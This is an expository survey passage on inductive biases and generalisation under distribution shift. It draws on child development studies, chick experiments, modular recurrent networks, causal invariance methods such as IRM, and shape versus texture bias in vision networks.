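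A 2014 experiment by Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik suggests that young children hold some assumptions more loosely than adults do. Four- and five-year-olds and adults watched a machine that lit up when certain blocks sat on it. Some participants saw that it needed two particular blocks at once. When new blocks appeared, the children were more willing than the adults to think the two-block rule still applied. Adults tended to go back to assuming that one block was enough.

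Computer simulations give this position partial support. In a 2025 study, Pandey and colleagues trained transformers, a general-purpose type of neural network, on what a simulated agent saw as it moved around a room containing one object. The networks grouped new objects by colour before training and by shape afterwards. This shift didn't happen when the researchers limited where the agent could move or look. But the agent moved at random, so the result shows the value of seeing an object from many angles, not that a learner gains anything by choosing what to look at.

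### Children and distorted pictures

If robustness came from long experience with poor viewing conditions, young children should have less of it than adults. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 categories. The researchers warped some pictures and turned up to 35% of the pixels black or white in others.

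The youngest children, aged four to six, made more mistakes overall. For example, they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. But distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults', which suggests that they knew fewer categories but were about as robust on the ones they knew. They also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults.

To compare children with networks, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. Twelve waking hours a day for five years come to roughly 80 million seconds. Counting one new image a minute gives about 1.3 million images, while counting one each time the eyes move to a new point gives about 200 million. Even on the highest count, the most robust network needed about ten times as many images as a teenager to reach similar accuracy. BiT-M, a less extreme network trained on 14 million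 images, did about as well as a child of six or seven who had seen a similar number, on one of the lower estimates. The comparison clearly depends on what counts as an image.

This is good evidence against a slow build-up of robustness during the school years, but it is weak evidence about what is innate, since a four-year-old has already seen a great deal. Huber and his co-authors mention several possible explanations, including built-in assumptions, the better quality of children's data, and extra training examples that people may create when they dream or imagine things. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) supports the data-quality explanation. Its networks learned from smoothly changing video that began blurred and gradually sharpened, as a baby's vision does, and this made them cope better with corrupted images.

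### Networks trained on a child's view

Giving a child's experience to a network with few built-in assumptions tests more directly what experience can teach. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used video from head cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Each child contributed between 137 and 194 hours. Orhan and Lake trained networks on the video without labels, then tested how useful the networks' outputs were for recognising and locating things in other pictures.

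Networks trained on a single child's video scored 65–70% as well as one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs. An untrained network scored about 19% on the same scale. The trained networks also grouped dogs, vehicles and food into rough categories of their own. Orhan and Lake conclude that an innate ability to pick out objects may be unnecessary for learning this much. But their networks gave more weight to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did, and did not separate objects cleanly. The video from all three children amounts to only about 40 days of waking life, and nobody knows whether a hundred times as much would fix these problems.

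Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much further with a different way of learning. Their network sees one frame of a video and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of the picture and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it. This treats parts that move together as one object, which is close to the assumption that babies made about the half-hidden rod. After training on 868 hours of video from children, the network performed nearly as well as specialised systems trained on human labels. It did about as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours from one child.

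A few months of a child's visual experience contain enough information to learn how objects move. But the researchers supplied the rule that parts which move together belong to one object, by building it into the test procedure. The learning method also matters. V-JEPA2, another video-learning system, did much worse on simple physical predictions when trained on the same children's recordings, although it did well when trained on its usual, larger collection. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content, and their results make a stronger case for the machinery.

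### Chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers cannot control everything a baby sees, but they can with a chick, which walks on its first day and follows the first object it sees. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one with a single virtual object that repeatedly moved behind one of two screens. For half of the chicks, the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind. For the others, it always reappeared from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. After four days and thousands of these events, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen, including the four that had only seen the object reappear at the other one.

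This looks like a hard bias, because the evidence did not change it. But each group had only four chicks, and a chick could pass the test by going to where it last saw the object. An earlier experiment makes that explanation less likely. In that experiment, a screen covered the object and carried it out of sight to one side, and seven of eight chicks still went to the correct screen. The chicks had never before seen one object hide another.

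Wood and colleagues don't conclude that the genome contains a rule about hidden objects. Before birth, waves of activity spread across the retina, and like objects, these waves have edges and move along continuous paths. A brain that links events close together in time could learn from the waves to expect continuity. Later experience also matters, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place do worse on such tests.

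Other work compares how well chicks and networks recognise an object from new angles. Wood (2013) raised each chick for its first week with one object that rocked through 60 degrees. The chick then chose between that object, seen from new angles, and an unfamiliar one that was often more similar, pixel by pixel, to what it had already seen. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) placed artificial agents in a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and rewarded them for finding novel sights, a simple form of curiosity. Recognition from new angles developed in 87% of the chicks but only 5% of the agents.

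Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, got a different result by training networks on pictures from the virtual chamber without requiring them to act. Networks trained with five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was easier for the networks than for the chicks in one respect, because a small classifier read the networks' outputs after training on labelled pictures of both objects, and the chicks had no labels. But most of the networks that learned from the order of the images could also tell the two objects apart without labels. The chamber therefore provides enough information to learn to tell the objects apart, and the agents' failure probably has more to do with how they explored and acted.

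The same study measured how built-in structure and learning can replace each other. Convolutional networks have a spatial bias, and adding layers strengthens it. Before any training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network scored 76.1%. Training with the most successful method added 28.8 percentage points to the small network and only 4.2 to the large one, so the small network ended with the higher score. Transformers, which lack this spatial bias, also learned the task but did slightly worse, so the bias was helpful but not necessary, at least for this skill.

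### Priors chosen after the fact

Many claims about human assumptions rest on Bayesian models, which fit people's judgements by giving some hypotheses higher priors. Suppose that people who have seen examples $X$ believe each hypothesis $h$ to degree $q(h)$. As long as every hypothesis allows the examples, a modeller can always choose the prior

$$p(h) \propto \frac{q(h)}{p(X \mid h)}$$

and Bayes' rule will then give back $q(h)$ exactly. A perfect fit to one set of judgements is therefore no evidence that people have that prior.

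Psychologists have made this objection in several forms. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many Bayesian models say little about how the mind works and that modellers rarely measure the environment their priors are supposed to reflect. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "just-so stories" because a modeller can adjust the priors and likelihoods to fit almost any behaviour. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that researchers tended to report tasks where their models succeeded, and made different modelling choices for different tasks.

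Noah Goodman and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in 2015. They denied that their models assume people reason perfectly, and defended the disputed choices as reasonable and open to testing in further experiments. Researchers can also measure a prior separately. Michael Frank and Goodman had done this in one of the criticised studies, a game in which participants guessed which object a speaker meant. They asked other participants which object they would expect the speaker to mean.

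The number game shows how a prior can be tested. If people who have seen only 16 think "powers of two" twice as likely as "even numbers", and the likelihood ratio is 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1, in favour of powers of two, then the prior odds for powers of two must be about 0.24 to 1. With that prior fixed, the model predicts odds of more than 1,100 to 1 after four powers of two. If people were still undecided then, the model would be wrong. The objection is therefore serious for a prior that researchers fit to the same judgements it explains, but much weaker for one that also predicts new judgements.

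### What is new for a person?

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, because nobody has a list of everything a person has seen, as researchers can have for a network's training set. The children in Huber's study had probably never seen a photograph with a third of its pixels turned black or white, but they had looked through falling snow and dirty windows. Their success might be either generalisation beyond their experience or ordinary interpolation within it.

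Novelty also depends on how the learner represents a case. A speckled picture of a cat may differ greatly from every earlier picture in its pixels but have a familiar outline. If the brain encodes outlines, the new picture falls among cases it already knows. Direct fit and built-in structure are therefore less opposed than they seem, because an inductive bias can determine which cases are close enough for interpolation to work.

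For the same reason, a bias that describes how someone generalises may not be what causes it. Orhan and Lake's networks learned to locate objects roughly, and a model with a prior for objects might predict their behaviour quite well, even though nobody had built such a prior into them. To show that a bias is a cause, an experimenter has to change it and keep the experience the same. The work on untrained convolutional networks did this, because scores rose when the researchers added layers and changed nothing else. The chick experiments do not identify the cause, because an inherited rule about hidden objects and a habit learned from retinal waves would both send a chick to the correct screen. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to disrupt the waves before the chick hatched.

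## Does building in modules and causal structure help when conditions change?

The designer of a learning program can add an assumption without changing the training data, whereas removing an inherited assumption from a chick is hard. Goyal and Bengio propose adding assumptions that they think people use in conscious thought. They argue that more data and computing power will not be enough without them.

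### Assumptions taken from conscious thought

A driver on the usual route home can chat to a passenger, but wants quiet on reaching an unexpected roadblock. Familiar situations call for fast, automatic processing, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called system 1. New ones seem to need system 2, the slow, step-by-step thinking that people can put into words. Goyal and Bengio think that neural networks are good at system 1 tasks, and that people owe much of their out-of-distribution generalisation to system 2.

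Bernard Baars's global workspace theory is an account of how such thinking might work. It holds that the brain has many specialist modules running in parallel and one small shared workspace. Attention selects a few items for the workspace, and all the modules then receive them. Because the workspace is so small, thinking has to proceed in steps that each involve only a few items. The modules also need a common format, so that the part of the brain that plans an escape from a fire can use the information whether it came from smell or sight. Goyal and Bengio expect this interchangeability to allow new combinations of old knowledge. The design could work in a machine even if the theory is wrong about brains.

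They turn this view into six assumptions about the world. One is that the things people have words for, such as balls and doors, are also the things that cause events, so a network should represent them and not just pixels. Another is that a change in conditions usually starts with an intervention on only one or two of these variables. For example, switching off a lamp alters nearly every pixel in a picture of the room, but a person can describe the change in a few words.

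Rules should be reusable, so that a network that has learned that hungry people look for food doesn't have to learn it again for John. Dependencies should also be sparse, meaning that each rule involves few variables. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" is a strong prediction based on few variables, whereas three pixels rarely determine a fourth. Goyal and Bengio add that causal chains are short, even between events far apart in time. A forgotten key explains why someone can't unlock a door ten hours later, whatever happened in between. Lastly, processing should depend on context, relying more on expectations in a dark room than in a bright one.

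Much of the support for this list comes from what people can say in a sentence. That is weaker evidence about the world than it seems, because people may not talk about things that take a thousand variables to describe. Goyal and Bengio accept that much knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never put into words, and they intend these assumptions only for the knowledge that is.

Reusable rules require a way to apply one computation to different objects. In an ordinary network each unit has fixed inputs, but attention lets the network choose them as it goes. Each object has a key, which describes what sort of thing it is, and a value, which holds its details. A computation has a query, which describes the sort of input it needs. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and each key has $d$ numbers, then

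$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a module that predicts bounces has scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three balls. The first ball gets about 94% of the weight, so the module receives almost exactly that ball's details. If another ball later matches the query better, the same module works on that one, with no new learning. This resembles a function in a program, which accepts any argument of the right type. Attention is the core of the transformer, so this bias is already widely used. Goyal and Bengio want sharper choices, because the softmax always mixes in a little of the other objects.

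### Recurrent independent mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built several of these assumptions into a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state forward. In an LSTM, the standard version, every part of the state can influence every other part. If the data come from $k$ unrelated processes, training has to push $(k-1)/k$ of those connections to exactly zero to keep the processes apart, which is five out of every six connections when there are six processes. Goyal and colleagues removed these connections from the start by dividing the state among separate modules, each with its own weights.

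At time $t$, module $k$ has the state $h_{t,k}$. It forms a query from this state and compares it with the parts of the current input, and also with a blank row of zeros. The modules compete for the input in the sense that only a fixed number of them become active, namely those that give the blank row the least weight. All the others keep their state, so $h_{t+1,k} = h_{t,k}$. Each active module updates itself from what it has read, $a_{t,k}$, using its own small LSTM:

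$$\tilde h_{t,k} = \text{LSTM}_k(h_{t,k},\, a_{t,k}).$$

The active modules then read from all the modules through a further round of attention:

$$h_{t+1,k} = \tilde h_{t,k} + \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the information available from module $j$, and $\alpha_{kj}$ is the weight module $k$ assigns to it. An inactive module can act as a memory because irrelevant input doesn't change it and active modules can still read from it.

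In one test, networks read a short string of characters followed by a run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the string. Every design learned to do this with 50 blanks. With 200 blanks, the modular network's loss (a measure of error, where zero is perfect) stayed at 0.00, while the loss rose to 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for an LSTM with the same state size.

The results were less clear-cut when the networks read handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained them on 14 × 14 pixel images and tested them on larger versions.

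| Network | Accuracy at 16 × 16 | At 19 × 19 | At 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM with the same size of state | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The advantage is large with four active modules but disappears with five, and the network then does worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19. In practice, users would have to choose the number of active modules without knowing the test conditions.

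The modular network also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM. This held when it was trained with four balls and tested with six to eight, and when a "curtain" hid part of the scene. Doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap, so the advantage probably wasn't due to capacity. In a game where an agent had to fetch a particular object, unfamiliar distracting objects hurt the modular agent much less than the LSTM agent. On the Atari games, removing the competition for input eliminated much of the improvement, but the network still beat the LSTM.

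These are real gains under changed conditions, and Goyal and colleagues traced some of them to particular parts of the design. But the tasks suited the network unusually well, because the balls move independently until they collide, which matches the structure built into the network. The team also did not try to beat highly tuned rivals.

### Do the modules specialise?

The explanation for these gains is that each module comes to handle one process. A good score doesn't establish that the modules have specialised this way, so Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created tasks in which they knew how the work should be divided among modules. In the simplest one, each example consists of two numbers and a code for a rule, and each rule combines the numbers with different weights. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had as many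 modules as there were rules. The out-of-distribution tests used inputs that were more widely spread than in training or sequences of a different length.

The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds. The first kind was a single large network. The second had modules and learned to choose which to use based on the whole input. The third also had modules, but chose based only on the rule's code. For the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

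The hand-assigned version performed best most often, both in and out of distribution, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. So specialisation does help, but the networks that had to learn the assignment mostly failed to find it, and usually beat the single large network by only a small margin. Some modules fell out of use while others covered several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure this collapse as $1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$, where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does. It is 0 if four modules each do a quarter of the work and 1 if any module does nothing. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, which is where specialisation would have helped most. It occurred even in the networks that selected modules using the code alone.

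The comparison doesn't test whether modules help more when data are scarce, as a good bias should, because the networks never ran out of fresh training examples. In other respects the tasks favoured modules about as much as any task could. Bengio co-wrote this paper and helped develop the programme it tests, which makes the finding more persuasive. Separate modules make a division of labour possible, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further inductive biases.

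### Why a causal predictor should survive a shift

The causal part of the programme starts from an asymmetry. Altitude affects temperature, but heating a town does not lift it. Data from one country fit equally well whichever way the probabilities are factored:

$$p(A,B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B),$$

where $A$ is altitude and $B$ is temperature. In a more mountainous country, $p(A)$ changes, but a town at a given altitude is about as cold as before, so $p(B \mid A)$ stays the same. In the other factorisation, both parts generally change. If each variable has ten possible values, the causal version has 9 numbers to relearn and the reverse version has 99. In a 2019 experiment that Goyal and Bengio describe, Bengio and colleagues found that a model with the causal direction did adapt faster. The advantage was clearest after 10 to 30 new examples and vanished with enough data.

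The same reasoning applies to prediction. If an outcome depends only on its direct causes and random noise, changing anything else leaves the relationship between the causes and the outcome intact. A predictor that uses only the causes should therefore work equally well after any such change. More precisely, its worst-case error is the lowest possible, provided that the data include all the causes and the mechanism does not change. A predictor that uses symptoms of a disease may do better on ordinary patients, but it has no such guarantee.

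### Learning what stays the same

Usually nobody knows the causes in advance. Arjovsky, working with Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, proposed finding stable cues by comparing several training environments. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. In its practical form it minimises

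$$\sum_e \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2_{\,w=1} \Big),$$

where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$ and $w$ is a number that scales the output up or down. If rescaling the output would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the method adds a penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the cows and camels example, let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, with equal numbers of each. The background cue $b$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and it matches the label in 90% of the pictures from one country and 80% of those from another. The shape cue $s$ matches the label in 75% of the pictures from both countries, because many of the animals are partly hidden. The two cues' errors are independent. The average of $b \times y$, written $m_e$, is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in the first country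 and $0.6$ in the second. The average of $s \times y$ is $0.5$ in both.

If error is the squared distance from the label, a predictor that outputs $a \times b$ has an error of $a^2 - 2am_e + 1$. The total over the two countries is lowest at $a = 0.7$, with errors of 0.37 and 0.65, or 1.02 in total. The best predictor from shape alone outputs $0.5 \times s$ and has an error of 0.75 in each country, or 1.50 in total. Ordinary training therefore favours the background. A predictor trained on both cues gives the background a weight of 0.60 and shape a weight of 0.29, so the background determines every answer.

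The gradient for the background predictor is $2a(a - m_e)$, or $-0.14$ in one country and $+0.14$ in the other, so relying slightly more on the background would reduce the error in the first country but increase it in the second. The squared gradients add up to 0.0392. For shape, both gradients are zero, so shape alone has the lower total once $\lambda$ is above about 12.5. The only other weighted sum of the two cues with zero penalty in both countries is the one that ignores both cues, so the best solution approaches pure shape as $\lambda$ grows.

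In a third country where the background matches the label only 10% of the time, the ordinary predictor is right 10% of the time and the shape predictor 75%. But if the background matches in 78% of pictures there, the ordinary predictor is more accurate. The method also depends on how many training environments there are and how they differ. If the background had matched in 90% of pictures from both countries, the method would not have penalised relying on it. And each environment gives only one equation, so with many background cues and two environments, some misleading combinations of cues will also go unpenalised.

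### Tests on real data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods of this kind work in practice. Earlier comparisons had used different networks and different data, and had often not said how to choose a model's settings when the test conditions are unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to make that choice. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing the settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods on all seven datasets.

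This might mean only that IRM and related methods are bad at finding causes in images. Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided that problem in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by choosing the causes themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, all with tabular data whose features people can interpret. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" group because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They then trained models on each group of features and tested them on new populations.

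Within statistical error, models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new populations. Their accuracy did not drop more than that of the other models when they moved to new populations. In the five tasks that had features classed as effects, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new populations. IRM and four similar methods, which the researchers could run on eight tasks, never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

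Part of the explanation is that the causal models had few features. To predict deaths in hospital they had 5 of the 7,491 available, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they mostly predicted the most common answer. But when Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of features per task, almost none beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped. That skill is surely a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support using only causal features.

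Nastl and Hardt question whether the theory's conditions hold in data like these, not the theory itself. If two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, so there is no reason to discard any variables. Causal relationships can also change from place to place. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

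### How large does the shift have to be?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. In the income task, the relationship between the outcome and features such as birthplace and race changed a lot between populations, while many non-causal features barely changed. They take this as a sign of wrongly classified features or unmeasured causes. They also simulated data from

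$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

with $x$ as the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ as the others. Training used $s = 1$. The model with all the features did better when $s$ was still 1 at test, and the model with only $x$ did better when $s$ was $-1$.

The simulation covers only these two values, but the formula also gives the crossover point. If the other features are independent of $x$ and contribute a variance of $B$ in training, and the noise has a variance of 1, then the expected squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2B$ with all the features and $1 + s^2B$ with $x$ alone. The causal model has the lower error only when $s$ is below one half, meaning that the other features have lost more than half their influence. Oddly, the "non-causal" variables help to determine $y$ in this equation, so it demonstrates the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes. That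 explains Nastl and Hardt's result and supports their practical advice for data like theirs.

If small shifts favour ordinary training, a benchmark with small shifts cannot show the benefit of causal methods. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a suitable benchmark must reverse misleading correlations in the test data, or at least weaken them enough. They show that on such benchmarks, accuracy in distribution is no longer strongly correlated with accuracy out of distribution. The requirement is fair, but it means that causal methods are for a particular kind of shift rather than for new conditions in general.

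*When Shifts Happen*, presented by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues in 2026, attributes the weak performance of causal features on new populations to hidden variables. Suppose that local wealth affects both people's diets and their risk of a disease, varies between regions and is missing from the data. The relationship between diet and disease will then differ by region even if diet is a true cause. A non-causal feature that reflects wealth, such as the type of car someone drives, can therefore improve predictions. In one comparison, XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, scored 69.9% on new populations with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%). IRM reached at most 64.9%.

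IRM's low scores also fit an argument in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) that the penalties in such methods can raise the training error and so hurt performance everywhere. In the cow example, a model cannot give up the background without some increase in training error. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error, so its method would not have rejected the background at all.

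Correct information can also harm generalisation. In *Meta Learning Not to Learn*, McConnell (2025) gave a network correct extra facts about each task in a simulation that also contained a misleading cue. The network improved in distribution but got much worse out of distribution, because the facts made the misleading cue easier to use. When McConnell also trained the network to ignore that cue, the same facts helped both in and out of distribution.

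*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of when causal knowledge helps. It covers cases where someone has plenty of old data, a few labelled examples from the new conditions and incomplete knowledge of the causes. For example, a doctor predicting skin cancer in a new population might know that one symptom varies with skin tone but be unsure about another. That leaves two candidate sets of features, one with the uncertain symptom and one without it. The paper's procedure trains a model on the old data for each set and uses the new examples to discard the bad ones. If none is good enough, it uses a model trained only on the new examples.

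For linear regression, they prove that this works if the best candidate's squared error is lower than the others' by roughly $\log M / n$, where $M$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of new examples. With a smaller gap, no method can reliably exploit the list of candidates. In favourable cases, the procedure needs on the order of $d$ new examples to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error with $d$ features, while learning from new examples alone takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$. For 20 features and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, that is about 20 examples instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. Larger shifts produce larger gaps, which makes causal knowledge easier to use.

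In the cow example, if the background matches the label only 10% of the time in the new country, ten labelled pictures will nearly always be enough to show that shape is the better cue. If the background matches 70% of the time and shape 75%, a simple comparison of accuracies needs more than 600 pictures before the difference exceeds two standard errors, but choosing the wrong cue then lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

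## Does recognising objects by shape make vision models robust?

Shape was the reliable cue in the cows and camels example, because a cow has the same shape whatever the background. Children also rely on shape more than texture, colour or size when they learn the names of objects, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. Researchers have tried to give vision networks the same bias, hoping to make them more robust.

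### How children extend a new name

In a 1988 experiment by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, children saw an unfamiliar object and heard it called a "dax". When asked which other objects were daxes, they mostly chose those with the same shape, even if the size or surface texture was different.

*How Specific is the Shape Bias?* reports that three-year-olds favour shape both when they extend a new name to other objects and when they pick out another object of the same kind. This suggests that the preference is more than a habit about words, and that children treat shape as a sign of what kind of thing an object is.

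Smith and her colleagues showed in 2002 that experience can strengthen the shape bias. Over several weeks, 17-month-olds played with objects from invented categories in which everything with the same name had the same shape. The children began to extend other new names by shape too, and they learned object names faster outside the laboratory. Since the researchers supplied the experience, the result is good evidence that the experience caused the change. The result also fits the marble model, with object names taking the place of bags.

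These experiments are about naming objects in plain view. They don't show that a preference for shape helps anyone recognise objects that are hard to see, such as a cat in fog. Researchers have mostly studied that question in neural networks.

### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. The researchers made these pictures with style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the local patterns of another. For example, combining a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin produces a cat-shaped object with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures, using only source images that all four of their networks recognised.

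Ten people and the four networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Their shape bias is

$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People scored 95.9%, while the networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%.

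The networks had learned from ImageNet, where texture is often enough to identify an object. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes but makes texture useless as a cue. The patch network scored only 10% on these stylised images, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%.

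Stylised training also improved robustness. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced an overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on ImageNet-C, a test with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, although the training images contained none of these corruptions. In a separate set of tests, a network trained only on stylised images performed better on nearly every distortion, but worse on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying on shape could explain why people are so robust, since noise and snow spoil textures more than outlines.

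But stylising the images both removed a misleading cue and gave the network much more varied pictures to learn from. Either change could have produced the improvement.

### Why networks prefer texture

The small detectors in convolutional networks don't seem to cause the preference for texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained two standard networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing convolution with attention in a network trained on ImageNet made little difference to its shape bias, which was 20.2% instead of 23.2%.

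Training mattered more. ImageNet networks usually learn from random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a photograph and so often cut off part of an object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, using larger random crops and altering half of the images with colour distortion, blur and noise raised the shape bias to 48.7% and accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 22.4% to 30.9%.

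Altering more of the images and training for longer then raised the shape bias by another 13.5 points, to 62.2%, but even on sketches, which have very little texture, accuracy stayed about the same, at 30.5%. Over the whole series, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The ordinary networks had learned about shape. A simple classifier using the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 66.2% of the conflicting pictures, compared with about 6% by guessing. But the network gave this information little weight in its final answer.

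### Shape or stylisation?

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations for the benefit of stylised training. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories, and also trained some versions on edge maps. Edge maps are white outlines on a black background, which preserve shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

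The table below gives the results for 100 pictures with conflicting cues and for photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. The values in the shape bias column come from applying the formula above to the answer counts.

| Training images added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
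| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs. Stylising the training images raised that accuracy by about 13 percentage points when they were photographs and 10 when they were edge maps. The most robust network learned from blended images and gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 categories and with other networks. They conclude that stylisation works as strong augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

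The size of the shape bias depends on how it is measured. Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs, but a lower score on the formula, because the stylised photographs almost eliminated texture answers. By either measure, training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias without improving robustness. However, edge maps look very unlike photographs, so training on them may have harmed the models in some other way that hid some benefit of using shape.

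The team also took the network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the few parameters that rescale signals inside it. This raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. This was not a fair test of robustness, because the adjustment used blurred images, but it suggests that ordinary training had already produced features that survive blur, just as it had produced features that capture shape.

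### Removing one cue at a time

A network's preference for one cue over another doesn't show how much it depends on either. Suppose a network gives a category three points if the texture matches and two if the shape matches. It labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant, by three points to two, and it always chooses texture in such conflicts, so its shape bias is zero. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, the network still labels it a cat, because the shape earns two points and no other category earns any.

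Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this distinction and raise three objections to the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The supposed textures contained colours and pieces of shape, such as recognisable parts of chairs. The textures also covered the whole picture, including the background, which favours texture in a network that adds up local evidence. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

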